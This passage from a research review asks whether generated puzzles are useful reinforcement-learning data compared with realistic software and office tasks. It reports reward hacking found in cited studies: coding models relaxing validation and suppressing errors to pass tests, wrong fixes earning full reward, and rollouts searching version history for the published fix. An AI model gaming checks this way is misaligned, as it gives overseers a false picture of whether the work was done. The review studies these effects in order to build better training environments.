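4. **Repeat the training with an uninformative reward.** Keep the puzzles and the number of steps, but reward responses at random or for their format alone. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this as a standard control.
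5. **Repeat the main comparison on another model family.** A gain that appears only in Qwen models may depend on something peculiar to their pretraining.

If the training starts with solutions from a stronger model, it helps to test the model after that stage as well, because only later gains can be attributed to the puzzles' reward.

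## Deciding when generated puzzles can stand in for real work

Most benchmarks on which puzzle training has raised scores resemble puzzles themselves. A competition mathematics problem, for example, contains everything the solver needs, and its answer is a single number that a program can check. Fixing a bug in a large program or preparing a budget for a client is quite different, so gains in mathematics are weak evidence that puzzle training prepares a model for such work.

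### What puzzles leave untrained

A generated puzzle usually guarantees six things that real work does not. The solver has complete information, knows all the rules, has a definite goal and needs no outside knowledge. It gives one short answer, and a program checks that answer exactly, using little compute.

The best evidence concerns the single-answer format. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, gave the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same optimization problems in three forms. In one problem, a shop must decide how much of each product to order in each period. In the first form, the prompt contains the whole problem, and the model can use Python to find a solution. In the other two, the model runs the shop through software tools, one step at a time, and stock it buys early takes up space later. These two forms differ in whether the model sees the demand for every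 product at the start or has to look it up.

The table gives average scores on five kinds of problem, before and after reinforcement learning on the form with hidden numbers. A score of 0 matches a simple default policy, and 1 is the best possible result.

| Form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written out | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| Acted out, numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Acted out, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

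The original model could work out solutions to these problems but couldn't carry them out. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 budget units in the first three periods. A puzzle that requires one answer doesn't train a model to act over many steps when early decisions limit later ones.

Hiding the numbers made less difference here, lowering the original model's score by only 0.027. That may understate how much complete information matters, because a score of 0.231 leaves little room for a drop, and after training the difference was 0.060. The original model also sometimes lacked the skill of gathering information. In one case it wrote that it needed to inspect the items, then acted after looking at four of the eight.

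The evidence on stated rules comes from software. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found many bug reports that left out something the tests required. When they added the missing requirement, a 9-billion-parameter model solved each of those tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. These requirements weren't in the report or the code, so the model could have learned them only by asking. A reasonable inference is that puzzles with complete rules never teach a model when to ask.

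Puzzles with a definite goal probably give a model little practice at deciding what a good result looks like. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from NVIDIA, describes office tasks in which the model has to read files, follow unwritten professional conventions and produce a document that a human evaluator would accept. NVIDIA's model scored 28.9 on GDPval, a benchmark of such tasks, after reinforcement learning on a broad mixture of tasks. Further training with specialist models as teachers, including one for office work, raised the score to 46.7. This is only indirect evidence about puzzles, because the broad mixture included some office tasks.

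An exact check rewards any solution that passes, regardless of its quality. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that coding models trained on test results alone increasingly relaxed validation and suppressed errors to pass the tests. When a second model also ranked the passing solutions by quality, the trained model tended to write smaller and more precise changes. These were software tasks, but a puzzle checker gives the same kind of pass-or-fail signal, so puzzles probably don't teach a model to prefer the better of two acceptable solutions.

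Because the puzzles need no outside knowledge, we can also infer that they don't teach a model facts or when to look one up. Maniparambil and colleagues started with a model that already knew mathematics, and they interpret its gains after puzzle training as better search and checking with that knowledge. If they're right, puzzles would do little for a model that didn't know the law or software library a task requires.

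### Realistic tasks with unreliable checks

Software tasks include much of what puzzles leave out, but their checks are weaker. A typical task comes from a real project and includes a bug report, the project's code, hidden tests and a reference fix by the project's developers. Standard validation confirms only that the tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 21,099 tasks from three public sets, R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, in *Arctic-SWE*. For each of the 17,861 tasks that passed standard validation, a language model tried to write a plausible but wrong fix and ran the tests on it. A wrong fix earned full reward in 5,351 of these tasks, about 30%. The researchers kept only 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose bug reports they rewrote because the tests required something the reports left out.

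Snowflake, the company that ran the audit, gives the example of a report requesting that the developers rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`. The line `EnumType = EnumMeta` passes all 20 tests, even though it only creates a second name for the same class.

Zhang and colleagues audited another collection, SWE-Gym, and found that tests also often reject correct fixes, as they did in 55% of 2,001 tasks. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had this flaw, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved, so a success rate of zero more often meant a bad test than just a hard problem. Wrong fixes also passed, making up 26% of the distinct passing fixes in a set of tasks that had survived the audit.

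Cleaning the tasks helps. Liu and colleagues compared their 7,500 selected tasks with 7,500 rejected ones from the same sources. The model trained on the selected tasks scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, at all five checkpoints. Zhang and colleagues found gains of 2.4 and 2.7 points on two benchmarks, averaged over three runs. Dropping only the tasks that the model never solved brought no such gain. This makes sense because those tasks provide almost no learning signal under GRPO.

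The two studies differ on whether strengthening weak tests helps. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu and colleagues trained on the same 4,889 tasks with the original tests and with stronger ones. The model scored 59.1% after 200 steps with the stronger tests, compared with a best of 55.5% in 350 steps with the original tests. Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit, probably because they changed less. They added tests to 143 of 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes, while Liu and colleagues strengthened every task in their comparison, whose original tests were all known to accept a wrong fix. Most of the *Arctic-SWE* comparisons also rest on single runs.

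Realistic tasks can also contain the answer. A project's version history often includes the later commit that fixed the bug. When Snowflake left that history in place in one run, the share of rollouts that searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps.

Generated puzzles have no published solutions for a model to find, but a shortcut that works on one puzzle can work on every puzzle from the same generator. Repairing the generator or checker once fixes all of its puzzles, while most software tasks have to be repaired one at a time. Zhang and colleagues tried to repair software tasks by adding the missing requirement to the bug report, but only 184 of 588 attempts passed their checks.

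Grading realistic work is also expensive, whereas checking a Sudoku grid costs almost nothing. Reinforcement learning for the larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* cost $2.6 million, and grading accounted for 12.7% of that, or about $330,000.

Realistic tasks can sometimes be checked exactly, though few kinds of work allow this. In the cybersecurity tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, the model has to write an input that triggers a known bug in real software, and a program accepts the input only if the crash has the right type and location.

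### Generated environments in which a model has to act

Shen and colleagues used a four-step method that kept the exact reward of a puzzle by solving each problem before building an environment around it.

1. A program draws the numbers for a mathematical problem. For the shop, these include demand, storage capacity and ordering fees. A conventional solver computes u*, the best possible result, and u₀, the result of a simple default policy.
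2. A language model receives the problem and a passage from a real document. It writes a setting with a database, instructions and at least ten tools. One environment might be about hardware supplies and another about school logistics.
3. A program runs the environment and, where possible, confirms that its results agree with the solver's. It rejects or regenerates the failures.
4. The model in training sees only what the tools return. If it achieves a result u, its reward is (u − u₀)/(u* − u₀), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

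For example, if the default policy earns 100 and the best plan earns 300, a model that earns 250 gets a reward of 0.75. A perfect score may be impossible, because the solver is given all the numbers in advance, while the model has to discover them.

The researchers made 3,300 environments this way for 1 to 3 cents each. Episodes averaged about 60 turns. They trained a model on three kinds of problem, and it also improved on all eight kinds they had left out. The average gain was 0.63 on other optimization problems but only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups with a different decision structure or restricted access to information.

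They also tested the model on three outside benchmarks. E-Commerce Bench simulates a year of running online stores, BFCL tests the use of software functions, and TravelBench tests trip planning. Qwen3.7-Max is a stronger model from the same company.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-Commerce Bench, average final balance | 54,294 | 182,844 | 165,224 |
| BFCL V4, ten categories | 61.25 | 64.08 | – |
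| TravelBench, plan quality | 0.700 | 0.794 | 0.891 |

The largest gain should be interpreted with some caution. Each average balance comes from only five runs, and the original model went bankrupt in one of its five. Several of the same researchers also built E-Commerce Bench, and running a store is similar to the inventory problems in the training set. Still, the store runs lasted over 1,100 turns, far longer than the training episodes.

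These environments no longer give the model complete information or require a single answer. But they still have exact goals and computable rules, and solving them takes little outside knowledge, so they don't teach a model to recognize a good report or detect that a customer has forgotten to mention something.

AI developers have generated environments that are closer to office work than puzzles are, but whose tasks can't be checked as exactly. *MiMo-V2.6* describes thousands of these environments. Language models plan a workplace, write its files and databases, and build local imitations of the software. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks the criteria about database values and file formats, and a language model judges the rest. The developers look for bad criteria by examining attempts from models of different strengths and by building solutions that only look right.

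*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) listed tool use among its reinforcement learning environments. For the later *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA generated 279,116 customer service conversations in 838 domains, up from 15,588 in 5 domains for an earlier model. Language models simulated the customer, the assistant and the software, and another judged the result. NVIDIA trained the new model to imitate these conversations, so they aren't evidence about reinforcement learning in such environments.

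*CUA-Gym* (2026) provides some evidence that variety matters here too. It used imitation websites to train models to operate computers, with a stronger model as the teacher. Training on 80 environments with 75 examples each worked better than training on 10 with 300 each. The 80-environment set also had twice as many examples in total, but the study tested an intermediate setting to separate the two effects and concluded that both variety and volume helped.

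### Puzzles in production models

Developers differ on whether to include puzzles in their reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the clearest figures, for a 12-billion-parameter model from JetBrains. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a model that also takes images and audio, and *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that is mostly about software.

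| Report | Puzzles | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | Reasoning Gym, 13% | Mathematics 23–28%, code 22%, instruction following 19–21%, tool use 12–14%, knowledge 4–9% |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | Reasoning Gym, share not stated | Mathematics, code, science, safety, tool use and others |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni*, image stage | About 12,000 items | About 28,000 items on charts and documents, 19,000 on science and mathematics |
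| *MiMo-V2.6* | No puzzle category | Coding 68%, design 13%, tool use 12%, cybersecurity 4%, context following 3% |
| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* | None listed | Code repositories, command-line tasks, mathematics with a code tool |

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* is harder to classify. Its broad mixture includes "inductive and transductive reasoning", which may cover puzzles, but it describes no specialist teacher for puzzles.

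When puzzles make up 13% of the training data, a model may still get very few examples of each task. The reasoning version of Mellum 2 trained for 100 steps with 256 prompts each. If the prompts followed the stated shares, it trained on about 3,500 puzzles, or about 35 for each of Reasoning Gym's roughly 100 tasks.

The Mellum 2 and Nemotron 3 Super reports describe no reinforcement learning run without the puzzles, so they can't show whether the puzzles helped. The SynLogic experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model is closer to a proper test. The evidence also comes from only four developers, and none of it covers a leading proprietary model.

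*Athanor* (2026), in which AI agents carried out the training research, shows how uncertain the choice can be. In one run with many logic puzzles, accuracy fell within ten steps from 0.67 to 0.61 in logic and from 0.52 to 0.45 in mathematics, and the agent cancelled the run. But the agents that produced the winning model also used generated logic puzzles, and they raised the puzzles' share as training went on. The amount of puzzle data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failed run.

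Developers want realistic environments. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI developers, including some environments. A vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint and hire consultants to write the grading criteria. American developers may pay four or five times as much for exclusive access. These prices don't show that models learn more per dollar from such environments than from puzzles.

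### Cheap practice or wasted compute

Supporters of puzzles see them as a low-compute way to practice general skills, such as keeping track of a problem's state, checking a result and abandoning a bad approach. Puzzles do take less compute. The model trained on ScaleLogic's logic problems ended up writing about 5,600 tokens per problem. A rollout in *MiMo-V2.6* averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, or about 20 or more times as many.

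He and colleagues add that a program can check problems that are too hard for the model that wrote them to solve. A Sudoku checker is as reliable on the hardest grid as on the easiest, whereas a language model that grades reports is limited by its own judgment.

The opposing view is that the same compute would do more good in realistic tasks, which also require checking and backtracking and teach tool use as well. Puzzles also take up space in each batch. NVIDIA trained specialist teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* partly because a growing number of environments had diluted the learning signal for each domain. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a compromise in which the model solves mathematics problems that have exact answers, but has to use the same kind of tool calls as in its coding tasks. This is meant to preserve its reasoning ability.

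The results of Shen and colleagues support part of each view. A model that scores 0.962 on written-out problems has little left to learn from more of them, and that skill did not help it much when it had to act. But the environments in which it learned to act were also generated, and had exact rewards. So whether the model has to act in a task may matter more than whether the task is generated or real. None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would give equal compute to puzzles and realistic tasks.

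Written-out puzzles make the most sense when the model still fails many of them and is meant for self-contained reasoning, such as mathematics or logic. They also suit developers who lack the resources to run long rollouts or audit every task, and researchers who need to know exactly what the training data contained.

Generated environments with hidden numbers are a better choice when the model can solve a written problem but fails when it has to act. They work best for jobs built around a math problem that a solver can handle, such as inventory, routing and scheduling.

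Realistic tasks are worth their cost when the work depends on large codebases, unwritten conventions or a reader's judgment, and when the developer has the resources to audit the tests and block access to published answers. To check whether the work depends on such context, a developer can rewrite a few dozen of the target tasks so that each prompt contains all the necessary information. If the model solves most of these but fails the originals, training on more self-contained puzzles is unlikely to help.
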